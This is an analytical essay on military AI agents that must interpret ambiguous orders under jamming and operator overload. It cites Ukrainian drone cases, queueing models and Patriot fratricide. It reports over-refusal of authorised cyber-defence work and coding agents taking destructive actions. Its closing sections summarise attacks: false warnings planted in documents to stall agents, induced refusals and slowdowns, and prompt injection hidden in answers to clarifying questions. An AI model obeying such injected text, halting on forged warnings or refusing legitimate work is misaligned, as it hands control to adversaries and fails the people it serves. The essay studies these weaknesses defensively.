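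In cyber operations, the time available to consult a person varies widely. In January 2003, a self-copying program called Slammer infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. An agent defending against a program that spreads this fast would have to disconnect machines first and ask afterwards. An agent preparing to break into an enemy network may have weeks, which is enough time to ask a person about every doubtful point.

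Planning usually leaves time for questions too. Even the hurried junior leaders described in the US Army's planning guidance have an hour or two, and an agent drafting a plan can mark any passage it is unsure about and continue with the rest. But the pace is rising. Kostiuk and colleagues report that software that searches drone and satellite footage for targets has cut the decision cycle in Ukraine from days to minutes.

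At the bridge, the time the commander has to answer depends on when the agent asks. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres in about 22 seconds. If a drone spots the truck five kilometres away and the agent asks then, the commander has six minutes.

### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

Most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats still need a continuous link to an operator. Without it, most fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to CSIS's mid-2026 analysis *Defining Autonomy*.

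Jamming doesn't always work. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* found that jamming control signals had not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, because their makers kept adapting. The video the drones sent back was more vulnerable. A commander might therefore be able to send "yes" or "no" to the bridge but not see the truck.

Links also fail for reasons other than jamming. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reported that the block was already making it harder for Russia to target Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Russian forces were already turning to substitutes, including mesh networks, in which each radio relays messages for the others.

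Both armies have also responded by letting drones do more without a link to their operators. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, is a modest example. The operator picks and locks on to a target, and software can finish the attack if the link then drops, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025.

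Ukraine did something similar in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, and could identify and prioritise targets themselves. In both cases, a person made the main decision while there was still a link.

The Russian V2U drone searches for targets with image-recognition software and can attack without an operator. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found only one satellite-navigation module on it and thought Russia had probably given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had none. In Mezha's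 *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov also describes at least three with no modem. Removing the modem leaves no signal for an enemy to jam, but it also means the drone can't ask an operator for clarification.

CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven Russian V2U drones detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and then attacked. The drones may still have had modems, as V2Us examined a month or two later did. The incident therefore doesn't necessarily show what a V2U does when cut off from its operators. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, records injuries from a V2U attack on a market.

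Analysts disagree about how independent the V2U is. CSIS called it fully autonomous in April 2026, but concluded a few months later that nobody had yet fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission alone, though Russia had come closest. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have a reason to publicise the threat but also have access to the wreckage.

A later case is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was one of a group of about six that gave off no radio signals. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed it to fly to the station, where its software would choose a final target, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths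 caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target.

Nobody could have called off that attack after launch, because the drone had no link. But a person had chosen to attack a petrol station, and the drone apparently steered badly rather than misunderstood its order. The reports on all these drones describe image recognition and do not mention orders in ordinary language. They are therefore only weak evidence of how a language-model agent would treat an unclear order, though they are good evidence of how jamming pushes armies to remove the human.

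Fully independent attacks are still unusual. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) found in March that military AI still mostly kept a human involved in decisions. But the trend is towards less contact with operators. In November, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reported that Russia was using drones and missiles that continue to guide themselves after losing the connection to their operator.

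### Keeping a person connected by cable

Fibre-optic control takes the opposite approach to the V2U. The drone trails a thin cable that carries video to the operator and commands back, so radio jamming has no effect. Kostiuk and colleagues give a range of 10 to 25 kilometres for Russian fibre-optic drones, with some reports of 50 or 65. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and CSIS notes that the extra weight reduces its payload and endurance.

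The armed ground vehicles at the bridge would benefit most from a cable. Kostiuk and colleagues describe unreliable communications as the main constraint on ground robots in Ukraine, most of which still need an operator within line of sight. Relay drones can extend the range, but the enemy detects them easily, and satellite links can fail under trees. An army could run cables to the few armed vehicles and leave the surveillance drones on radio.

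A cable would let the commander answer, unless traffic or shelling cut it. The commander would still need to be at the other end, with the authority and time to decide.

### Fallbacks at the bridge

Suppose the convoy is halfway across the bridge when the radio goes silent. A truck has ignored the warnings and is still coming. The common fallbacks for a lost link would work out differently here:

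| Fallback | What the agent does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps the ground vehicles across the road, holds fire and keeps watching | A truck bomb may get past the vehicles |
| Return | Sends the vehicles and drones back to base | The road is open while the convoy is on the bridge |
| Continue the last approved task | Keeps warning drivers and turning them back | The agent may think the task includes firing |
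| Self-disable | Locks the weapons, and may also erase data | The weapons may be useless when an answer finally arrives |

Returning is a sensible default for a surveillance drone with nothing left to watch, but it would be the worst choice for a vehicle blocking the road. Continuing the last approved task can also be unsafe, because the agent may not know what the commander approved. The order "Keep the bridge clear" was ambiguous before the link failed and still is. The agent can safely continue only the part that both readings share, which is watching the road and turning drivers back.

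Self-disabling protects secrets as well as people. Some of the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and Meduza reports that Ukrainian experts could read unencrypted terrain images and target-recognition code from a recovered computer. An army that expects to lose vehicles has good reason to erase their data. But a vehicle that treats a brief loss of signal as capture could disable itself in the middle of the crossing. Locking the weapon is better than destroying its software because an operator can undo the lock.

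Holding is risky too. The Navy's boats came to no reported harm when they lost Starlink, because they were in a test off California. In a battle, two dozen boats drifting for an hour would be easy targets, and any ships relying on them for protection would be exposed.

Before the convoy set off, the agent could hold it back while waiting for an answer. Stopping it now would leave it stationary on a bridge. RSIS (2026), an international-studies school in Singapore, reports that analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by Ukrainian drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres. Some of these drones can home in on a target despite jamming, so an enemy drone may still be able to attack while jamming keeps the agent from asking a question. The agent should hold its own fire and, if a short-range radio still works, urge the convoy to keep moving.

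Different parts of the system therefore need different fallbacks. For example, the weapons could lock and the vehicles could stay across the road, while one drone watches the truck and another climbs to look for a signal.

### Does the middle path collapse?

A sceptic could reply that these arrangements avoid the hard case, in which the truck keeps coming and nobody answers. The agent will then either fire, which means acting on a guess about what the commander wants, or hold fire, which is a halt. On this view, asking was meant to give the agent an alternative to guessing and halting, but it does so only when someone answers.

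The objection is stronger than it first looks because communication links don't fail at random. An enemy attacking a convoy is likely to jam its radios at the same time, and may do so because the agent halts when it gets no answer. The earlier calculation used a single probability that an answer would arrive, but that probability could be high on a quiet afternoon and close to zero when a truck bomb approaches. An agent that gets answers to 95% of its questions over a year may get hardly any to its questions about force.

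But the objection also assumes that the agent knows only the original order when nobody can answer its questions. An army can do a good deal beforehand to give it more information.

### Settling the question before departure

The simplest solution is for the agent to ask before the link is at risk. In a backbrief, it could ask, "If a truck ignores my warnings and I can't reach you, do I fire?" If the commander says no, the agent has an instruction to hold fire if it loses contact and doesn't have to guess. People likewise chose the targets of the Molniya and Spiderweb drones before the signal failed.

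Deciding in advance works only for doubts that somebody notices in time. A model that identifies only one reading of an order will not request clarification, and the commander may not think of another reading either. Deciding early also doesn't make the order a good one. For example, the operator who sent a drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had decided on the target in advance.

The commander can go further and tell the agent in advance what to do in each of several foreseeable situations, such as when a truck stops short, an ambulance arrives, or a vehicle forces its way past the roadblock. But circumstances combine. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the driver has ignored the warnings, whether there are passengers, whether the convoy is on the bridge and whether the truck is speeding up, produce 16 cases. Ten such facts produce 1,024, more than any commander will go through.

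The answers are also orders in ordinary language, so they have ambiguities of their own. "Fire if the truck is clearly hostile" moves the ambiguity from "clear" to "hostile". Even a precise answer depends on the agent correctly judging whether its condition has been met.

A list therefore needs a final rule for everything it leaves out, such as "otherwise, hold fire and keep the road blocked". The sceptic is partly right, because that rule is a halt, but a commander has chosen it after considering its possible downsides.

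### Authority that runs out

A commander could authorise force in advance but limit how long the permission lasts. For example, the commander might allow the agent to stop vehicles by force until 14:30, and after that only to warn and block them. This would prevent an agent that has been out of contact for hours from relying on a decision made for a different situation.

It is difficult to choose when a permission should expire. If the convoy is late and its last vehicles reach the bridge at 14:40, the permission will have run out before they need it. If the limit is generous, the permission may outlast the reason for it. In Tan's example of the tank formation that scatters, reconnaissance had spotted the tanks 20 minutes before the swarm launched, so a ten-minute limit would have made the swarm seek fresh approval. No useful limit is short enough to guard against a driver at the bridge climbing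 out with raised hands, which takes only a few seconds.

The permission could instead end with an event, such as the last vehicle crossing. The agent would then have to recognise the event, and the order would need to specify whether "across" means off the bridge or safely down the road. Using both limits, whichever comes first, reduces the risk that the agent will act on outdated permission but increases the risk that it will lose permission too early.

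### Steps the agent can undo

While nobody can answer, the agent could restrict itself to actions that someone can later reverse. It could move a ground vehicle across the road, fire a flare, tell the convoy to speed up, or send a drone higher to find a signal. This is the most useful approach in practice because it gives the agent plenty to do besides shooting or standing still. It suits cyber defence particularly well, since an operator can usually reconnect a computer that an agent has cut off by mistake.

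Reversibility is hard to judge because undoing an action may not undo its effects. The agent can move its vehicle off the road again, but if the roadblock delayed an ambulance for ten minutes, the patient may have died. Disconnecting a computer that runs a hospital's ventilators or directs air defences could also cause harm that reconnecting it would not undo. Designers would have to list the permitted steps for each mission, because an agent that chose them itself could repeat the mistakes of the coding agents that treated destructive actions as routine cleanup.

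The rule of taking only reversible steps also fails when doing nothing is irreversible. If the truck is carrying explosives, people could die because the agent held fire. Restricting the agent to reversible steps amounts to deciding that it would be worse for a machine to kill the wrong people than to fail to save others. Many commanders would accept that judgment, but they should do so knowingly.

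### Questions that fit a weak link

A link too poor for video may still carry a short text message. At 100 bits per second, the message "T4 NO STOP. FORCE Y/N", which has 21 characters of eight bits each, would take about 1.7 seconds to send. One second of video recorded at two million bits per second would take more than five and a half hours. The answer needs only one character, but a sensible system would repeat it, because one corrupted character could turn "no" into "yes".

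A short message leaves out context. The commander learns that truck 4 has not stopped, but not that there are children in the back. The agent and commander could agree on codes beforehand, with one letter for visible passengers and another for a convoy still on the bridge, but these would cover only the situations they foresaw. If the agent has no code for what it sees, it should take the extra seconds to describe it in plain words.

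Sending a message can also reveal the sender's location. Armies in Ukraine locate radios by their signals, so an agent that keeps repeating an unanswered question may attract fire and should limit its attempts. Shortening the question does not help if no messages can get through.

### Asking someone closer

When the agent can't reach the commander who gave the order, other people may still be only a few hundred metres away. The agent could warn the convoy by short-range radio, loudspeaker or flashing light: "Truck approaching from the north. It has ignored two warnings." The soldiers can then look at the truck and decide whether to defend themselves under their own rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force.

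That is not quite the same as asking them to authorise the agent to fire. The convoy's commander may have no authority over the agent's weapons, so the original order should name who takes over if the first commander cannot answer. The soldiers may also have a worse view than the drone and only seconds to react. But they are people at the scene, with more authority to act than the agent has.

None of this helps if the truck is seconds away, the convoy hasn't heard the warning and no earlier instruction covers the case. The agent must then either hold fire or shoot, and a commander has to decide before departure the risk of which action to accept. If neither risk is acceptable, the agent should not be guarding the bridge without a soldier beside it.

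## Can operators keep up with the questions?

Even with a working radio link, an operator may be too busy with questions from other agents to answer. Waiting times rise steeply as an operator nears full capacity, and tired or hurried people tend to approve whatever appears on the screen.

### A worked queue

Suppose one operator supervises 40 agents and takes an average of 90 seconds to read a question, look at the situation and reply. That operator can answer 40 questions an hour. If each agent asks one question every two hours, the operator receives 20 an hour.

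A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the mean time from asking a question to receiving an answer:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

μ is the number of questions the operator can answer in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive. The model assumes that questions arrive randomly and independently, that answer times vary randomly around the average, and that the operator answers questions in the order they arrive. At 20 questions an hour, W is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes.

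The last column of the table gives the chance of an answer within six minutes. That is how long the commander has at the bridge if a drone spots the truck five kilometres away.

| Questions per hour | Each agent asks every | Mean time to an answer | Answered within six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 86% |
| 30 | 80 minutes | 6 minutes | 63% |
| 36 | 67 minutes | 15 minutes | 33% |
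| 38 | 63 minutes | 30 minutes | 18% |
| 40 | 1 hour | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

At 20 questions an hour, the operator is free for half of every hour and can easily catch up after several questions arrive together. At 36 questions an hour, the operator has only six spare minutes. Two more questions an hour cut that to three minutes and double the average wait. A small increase in questions can therefore overwhelm a team that seemed to be coping. Models differ widely in how often they ask, so a software update could be enough to cause that increase.

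The figures depend on the assumptions. If every question took exactly 90 seconds, the mean time to get an answer at 36 questions an hour would be about 8 minutes, though the queue would still grow without limit at 40 an hour. Agents that halt while they wait send no new questions, so a real queue would eventually level off, but only because many agents had stopped work.

The least realistic assumption is that agents ask independently. Suppose headquarters sends all 40 agents an order that conflicts with an earlier one, and they all ask about it at once. The last agent waits an hour. If ordinary questions keep arriving, the operator needs two hours to clear the backlog at 20 new questions an hour and ten hours at 36. Such a surge is more likely when the agents are copies of one model, because wording that confuses one will probably confuse the rest.

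*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, also treats escalation as a queue. Under its rules, asking is too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which somebody could still undo the action. If no operator can answer within that time, the system must treat the action as denied, so the agent at the bridge would hold fire. According to *SARC*, designers cannot decide when agents should ask without also deciding how many operators to provide.

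### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers were studying this limit long before language models. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave that name to the number of robots one person can operate at once. The usual estimate is:

Fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is the average time between one moment when a robot needs its operator and the next. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it, including working out what is going on. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's tests with simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight. Olsen and Wood expected that number to vary greatly with the task.

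*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality system for supervising drones, measured how long pilots spent on different tasks. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control 38, and checking a drone's take-off after charging 5. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Since roughly half of these interactions were quick take-off checks, the figures imply that one pilot could handle about nine to twelve drones.

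For the agents in the queue, which need 90 seconds every two hours, the formula gives a fan-out of 80. But 80 agents would send 40 questions an hour, and the queue would grow without limit. Fan-out is an upper limit that ignores waiting, so a safe number of agents is well below it. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would occupy between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, but similarly warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

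### One commander, a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop robot swarms for fighting in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports workload measurements for one team's commanders at the final exercise in November 2021. A commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders, such as to survey a building, and software usually chose the vehicles. In one shift, one commander deployed 103 different ground and air vehicles, some of them simulated.

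The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. About 3% of the 12,181 estimates showed overload, but these came from eight of the twelve shifts. During the busiest 35 minutes, when important visitors were watching, 16% did. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened when the communications network kept failing and hardly any vehicles were flying, so the number of robots was not the cause. An agent that asked about the truck at the start of that overload could have lost most of its six minutes.

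Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm. But both of their commanders had helped build the system, and the researchers estimated visual workload with a model because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. Other people changed batteries and monitored safety. A different OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work among five roles, including a commander who set the plan and an operator who turned it into orders for the swarm.

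The trials also provide little evidence about clarification, because the vehicles reported failures and tried to get past obstructions by themselves but did not ask what an order meant. When the commanders could not rely on the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them individually, one felt "red lined". An agent that asks its operator to settle every detail could cause the same problem.

### The time it takes to refocus

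Both OFFSET commanders said that communicating with team-mates added to their workload. One described making a "context switch" to understand what a colleague wanted, then a second one to return to the virtual battlefield.

*Souffleur* (2026), a paper on displays for voice assistants, summarises research on interruptions. People finish interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort. After an alert, they often take many minutes to return to what they were doing. One explanation is that the memory of a goal fades while attention is elsewhere. Visible reminders and a warning before the interruption help people recall the goal sooner.

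These studies mostly concern office work and everyday settings, so "many minutes" may not apply to an operator whose whole job is answering agents. But even a short delay matters in a queue. If each question requires an extra 30 seconds of refocusing, the operator's capacity drops from 40 questions an hour to 30. At 20 questions an hour, the mean wait doubles from 3 minutes to 6, and at 36 the operator can no longer keep up.

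A sudden surge of questions may also make the operator less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and tried to name the colour of one that vanished. Adding a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight at once lowered it. Several participants described large jumps as stressful or disorienting. Watching coloured dots is much simpler than interpreting an order, so the result is only weak evidence of how an operator would react if 40 agents asked for help at once.

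### Approving by habit

An operator can keep the queue of questions short by answering without thinking. The clearest evidence comes from civilian coding agents, which ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

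To find out, the company had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An operator answering 20 questions an hour would reach 50 in two and a half hours.

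The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, but people doing real work describe the same habit. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping checks under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In many of these, the user switched on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests. In others, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do.

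A clarifying question may get more thought than a permission request such as "Proceed with force? Y/N", because the operator has to choose between readings of the order. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

### The Patriot crews

Soldiers can also defer to a machine when lives are at stake. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only a minute to question the system's classification. Another Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Breaking Defense, two of the 11 Patriot launches in that campaign hit allied aircraft.

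Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the batteries went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which they could not respond to in time without considerable autonomy. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army Research Laboratory later began a review because a general was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

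The psychologist John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. Hawley (2017) blames a complex mix of human and machine failures, so it would be unfair to say the crews merely pressed a button. Involving more people also did not guarantee that someone would catch an error. According to a Washington Post report listed in the AI Incident Database, investigators attributed the loss of the Navy jet to operators at two batteries and a command centre.

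### Why a rushed answer can be worse than none

If nobody answers its question, the agent uses the fallback that a commander chose in advance. A careless "yes" from an operator overrides that fallback, even though it gives the agent no information about what the commander wants.

In the bridge calculation, the agent was 70% sure that the commander wanted traffic turned away. Halting was worth −8 and opening fire −67. Suppose the agent asks, "Do I use force?" and a hurried operator taps "yes" without reading the question. The agent takes this as an instruction and fires, so asking has led to a worse choice than halting without asking.

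Firing is better than halting only if the operator is about 12 times as likely to say "yes" when the commander wanted force as when the commander did not. An operator who approves 97% of all requests falls far short of that ratio, because they say "yes" to nearly every request whatever the commander wants.

The operator's answer also makes the agent's guess look authorised. The terminate-or-seek-input clause requires operator input but does not require the operator to think before giving it. The record will show that a person approved the shot, and investigators may blame that person for a decision the agent had effectively made.

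Operators need a way to reply "I can't judge this", so that the agent can use its fallback or ask someone else. Armies can also check whether operators are approving requests out of habit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

### Ranking questions by consequence

If six of the 36 questions an hour concern force and the operator always takes those next, their mean time to an answer in the queue model falls from 15 minutes to about 3, while the mean for the other 30 rises to about 17. This is a good tradeoff if the other questions concern routine matters such as camera angles.

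Some evidence suggests that sending reviewers fewer cases also improves their answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study in which sending reviewers only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having them review everything, with the same rate of false alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found that sending a reviewer every action was less safe than sending only some, in a simulation with an assumed rate of fatigue.

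If the agent ranks its own questions, however, misreading an order may also lead it to rank its question about that order too low. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots also decide whether to join the queue at all, which would make such a mistake harder to notice. And if agents learn that urgent questions get quicker answers, they may label everything urgent, and the wait would return to 15 minutes.

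Even an accurate score for each question is not enough to decide which to answer first, because the best choice can depend on which other questions are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that share one person and can search their records for an answer while they wait. In one example, the first agent has an urgent question but a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, while the second has a less urgent question and only a 10% chance. If those are the only two agents, the person should help the first. If a third agent arrives with a question that only a person can answer, the person should start with the second agent, because the first will probably find its own answer and leave the person time to help the third.

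Wang and colleagues built a method that accounts for these interactions. In simulations with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined burden of delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with simple rules for when to ask. With 48 tasks, the reduction reached 59% compared with always asking. Part of the benefit comes from letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer, a feature any military system could copy. But the model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess, so it leaves out the two main dangers at the bridge.

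If the queue is still too long, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

### Grouping questions and proposing an answer

Grouping questions helps most when one event confuses many agents. If software recognises that 40 agents are asking the same thing about a new order, the operator can answer them all in 90 seconds instead of an hour. Similarly, coding tools can ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Users reject plans more often than single steps, which suggests that they examine plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to object to.

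Giving one answer to similar questions from several agents is risky because the agents may be in different situations. "Do I stop vehicles that ignore the warnings?" may deserve a yes at an empty military checkpoint and a no on a public bridge, and a single wrong answer reaches every agent in the group. The software should show the operator how the situations differ and keep questions about force separate unless the facts match. Standing permissions carry a similar risk, because an "always allow" setting can widen what an agent may do without the operator noticing.

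An agent can also save time by proposing a default reading: "I take this to mean turn traffic back and hold fire. Correct?" If that cut the average answer from 90 seconds to 60, the operator could handle 60 questions an hour, and the mean wait at 36 questions an hour would fall from 15 minutes to two and a half. The 30-second saving is an assumption, but a proposal that explains the agent's doubt would give the operator something to work from. According to the same survey of coding tools, a prompt that only asks "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing.

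A default also encourages the operator to agree. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how people who rely on automated systems fail to notice or correct the systems' errors. The Patriot crew accepted such a default when the system classified the Tornado as a missile. An agent should therefore propose a default only when a mistaken "yes" would do little harm. When an order involves force, the agent should present both readings equally, with neither preselected.

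### Sending questions to someone else

If a second operator joins a queue that receives 36 questions an hour, the mean time to an answer falls from 15 minutes to just under 2, because one operator can usually start on a question while the other is busy.

That calculation assumes that either operator can answer any question, which is often untrue of ambiguous orders. Someone who wrote the order or knows that stretch of road will answer faster and more accurately than another operator. But if each question must go to a particular person, sharing the work helps less. During a crisis in one sector, all 36 questions can go to the same operator, who falls 15 minutes behind while a colleague has nothing to do.

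In its last shift, the OFFSET team tried splitting the site between two commanders, one responsible for the west side and the other for the east. One commander said this lowered the workload, but the other felt it rise because of extra talk in the room and uncertainty about whose orders had caused events near the boundary. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs that operators who supervise robots together may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. An army that adds a second operator should therefore avoid doubling the number of agents.

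Routing works best if the question comes with context, including the original order, the competing readings and what the agent can see. Otherwise the new person has to ask questions too.

### Letting another AI screen the questions

A second AI could remove questions that the orders already answer and pass the rest to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's screening program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the human tester had approved, and in only six it allowed a command that the tester had rejected.

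Records of real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the screener. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. It also reports that the screener missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks even after improvements, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

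The experiment involved judging whether a command was obviously dangerous, which is easier than working out what a commander meant. Anthropic's program has sometimes mistaken a vague request for consent. A military screener with that weakness might delete the question about the truck because it mistakenly treats the question as already answered.

A screener also cannot supply the operator input that Directive 3000.09 requires. It could safely sort and group questions about the use of force, but it should not be allowed to discard them.

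## How could an adversary exploit an agent that stops and asks?

If an agent stops when it is in doubt, an enemy can delay it by creating doubt, without destroying it or breaking into its software. The enemy can also trigger too many questions, block or forge the answers, or listen in. Most of the evidence comes from civilian software, but armies used forms of several of these attacks long before AI.

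### Making the agent doubt

At the bridge, an enemy might want the agent to hesitate over a truck bomb, or to hold the convoy on the near bank where artillery can reach it. A delay of a few minutes could be enough for either attack to succeed.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested how easily a false warning stops an AI agent. Xiao planted a notice of an "urgent compliance hold" in documents that agents had to read for office tasks. The notice described itself as unverified, and the official records showed no hold, so the agents should have gone ahead, checking first if necessary. Three models attempted 51 tasks with their normal instructions, and again with an added instruction to put caution first. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed without the notice but failed with it.

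| Model | Normal instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

The added instruction told the agent to look for any sign of risk and to stop and ask if unsure, which resembles what an army might write. Gemini still completed 96% of tasks with no notice, so a test without an enemy would not have revealed the weakness. GPT-5.4's figures are harder to interpret because the instruction also made it fail more tasks with no notice.

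Models may also react to alarming words more than to facts. In seven further tasks, the documents contained a real restriction that the agent should have respected. DeepSeek stopped every time when the restriction appeared as a loud warning, and never when it appeared as plain facts. The sample is tiny, and Xiao did not find the pattern consistently in a second set of tasks. An agent with this habit would stop for a false warning if it sounded alarming, and would miss a real danger if the documents described it plainly.

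Some models refuse legitimate defensive work even when no attacker is trying to make them refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. A cyber-defence agent can hardly avoid such words. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can trigger false alarms in a model's safeguards to block legitimate requests.

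An enemy may be able to slow or stop an agent without making it ask or refuse. *OverThink* (2025) describes attacks that slow down reasoning models by giving them irrelevant problems to solve, and *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes attacks that make AI-controlled robots freeze.

None of this research tested weapons. Xiao's result applies best to intelligence and cyber agents, which read a lot of material that an enemy can write or alter. It applies less well to the bridge, where most of the doubt would come from what the cameras show. Xiao also had to drop 12 of the original 63 tasks because the software did not pass the planted text to the agent, which is another argument for fixed order forms.

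The law of war forbids killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, but some forces ignore this rule. If agents reliably halt for ambulances, such a force has a reason to put a bomb in one. After a few such attacks, commanders may tell their agents to stop halting, which would endanger real ambulances.

### Swamping the people who answer

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some taxis waited long enough to add to the congestion, and the company paused its service.

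The Waymo incident is a good comparison, even though nobody attacked, because one event can also confuse many military agents at once. An enemy could choose when to cause such an event, and would gain both from agents sitting idle and from people approving requests in a hurry. Agents that stop for approval are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed 21 systems and found that 15 ask people to approve actions as they arise.

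Waymo's remedy was to send its whole fleet more information about power cuts so that the cars would ask less often. An army could similarly send every agent the same clarification. But an enemy who corrupted that information would mislead all the agents at once.

### Cutting the link

An enemy can jam the agent's link to choose when it begins its fallback, the action it takes when it can't reach a human. If the enemy also knows what the fallback is, it can trigger it at the worst moment, for example by making the agent return to base just as the truck approaches.

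This may have happened to an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that Iran captured in December 2011. An Iranian engineer later claimed that jamming had forced the drone onto autopilot and that false navigation signals had then led it to land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence does not show which account is correct.

The drone did not run on a language model, but any vehicle can lose its radio link. Jamming disrupts an agent less if it never asks for clarification, but its commander also loses the ability to correct it.

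### Answering in the commander's place

A forged answer can do more than delay an agent. It can make the agent do what the enemy wants.

In October 1943, during a raid on Kassel, the Royal Air Force began using German speakers to impersonate Luftwaffe controllers over the radio. They countermanded the real controllers' orders and could send night-fighter pilots to the wrong place or tell them to land. The Luftwaffe switched to female controllers, and the British responded with German-speaking women.

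*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar trick on ten models, using 728 combinations of a task and an attack. In one condition, the agent had complete instructions and came across a hostile instruction in material it looked up. In another, the request lacked a detail, the agent asked for it, and the hostile instruction arrived as part of the reply. The attack's success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions.

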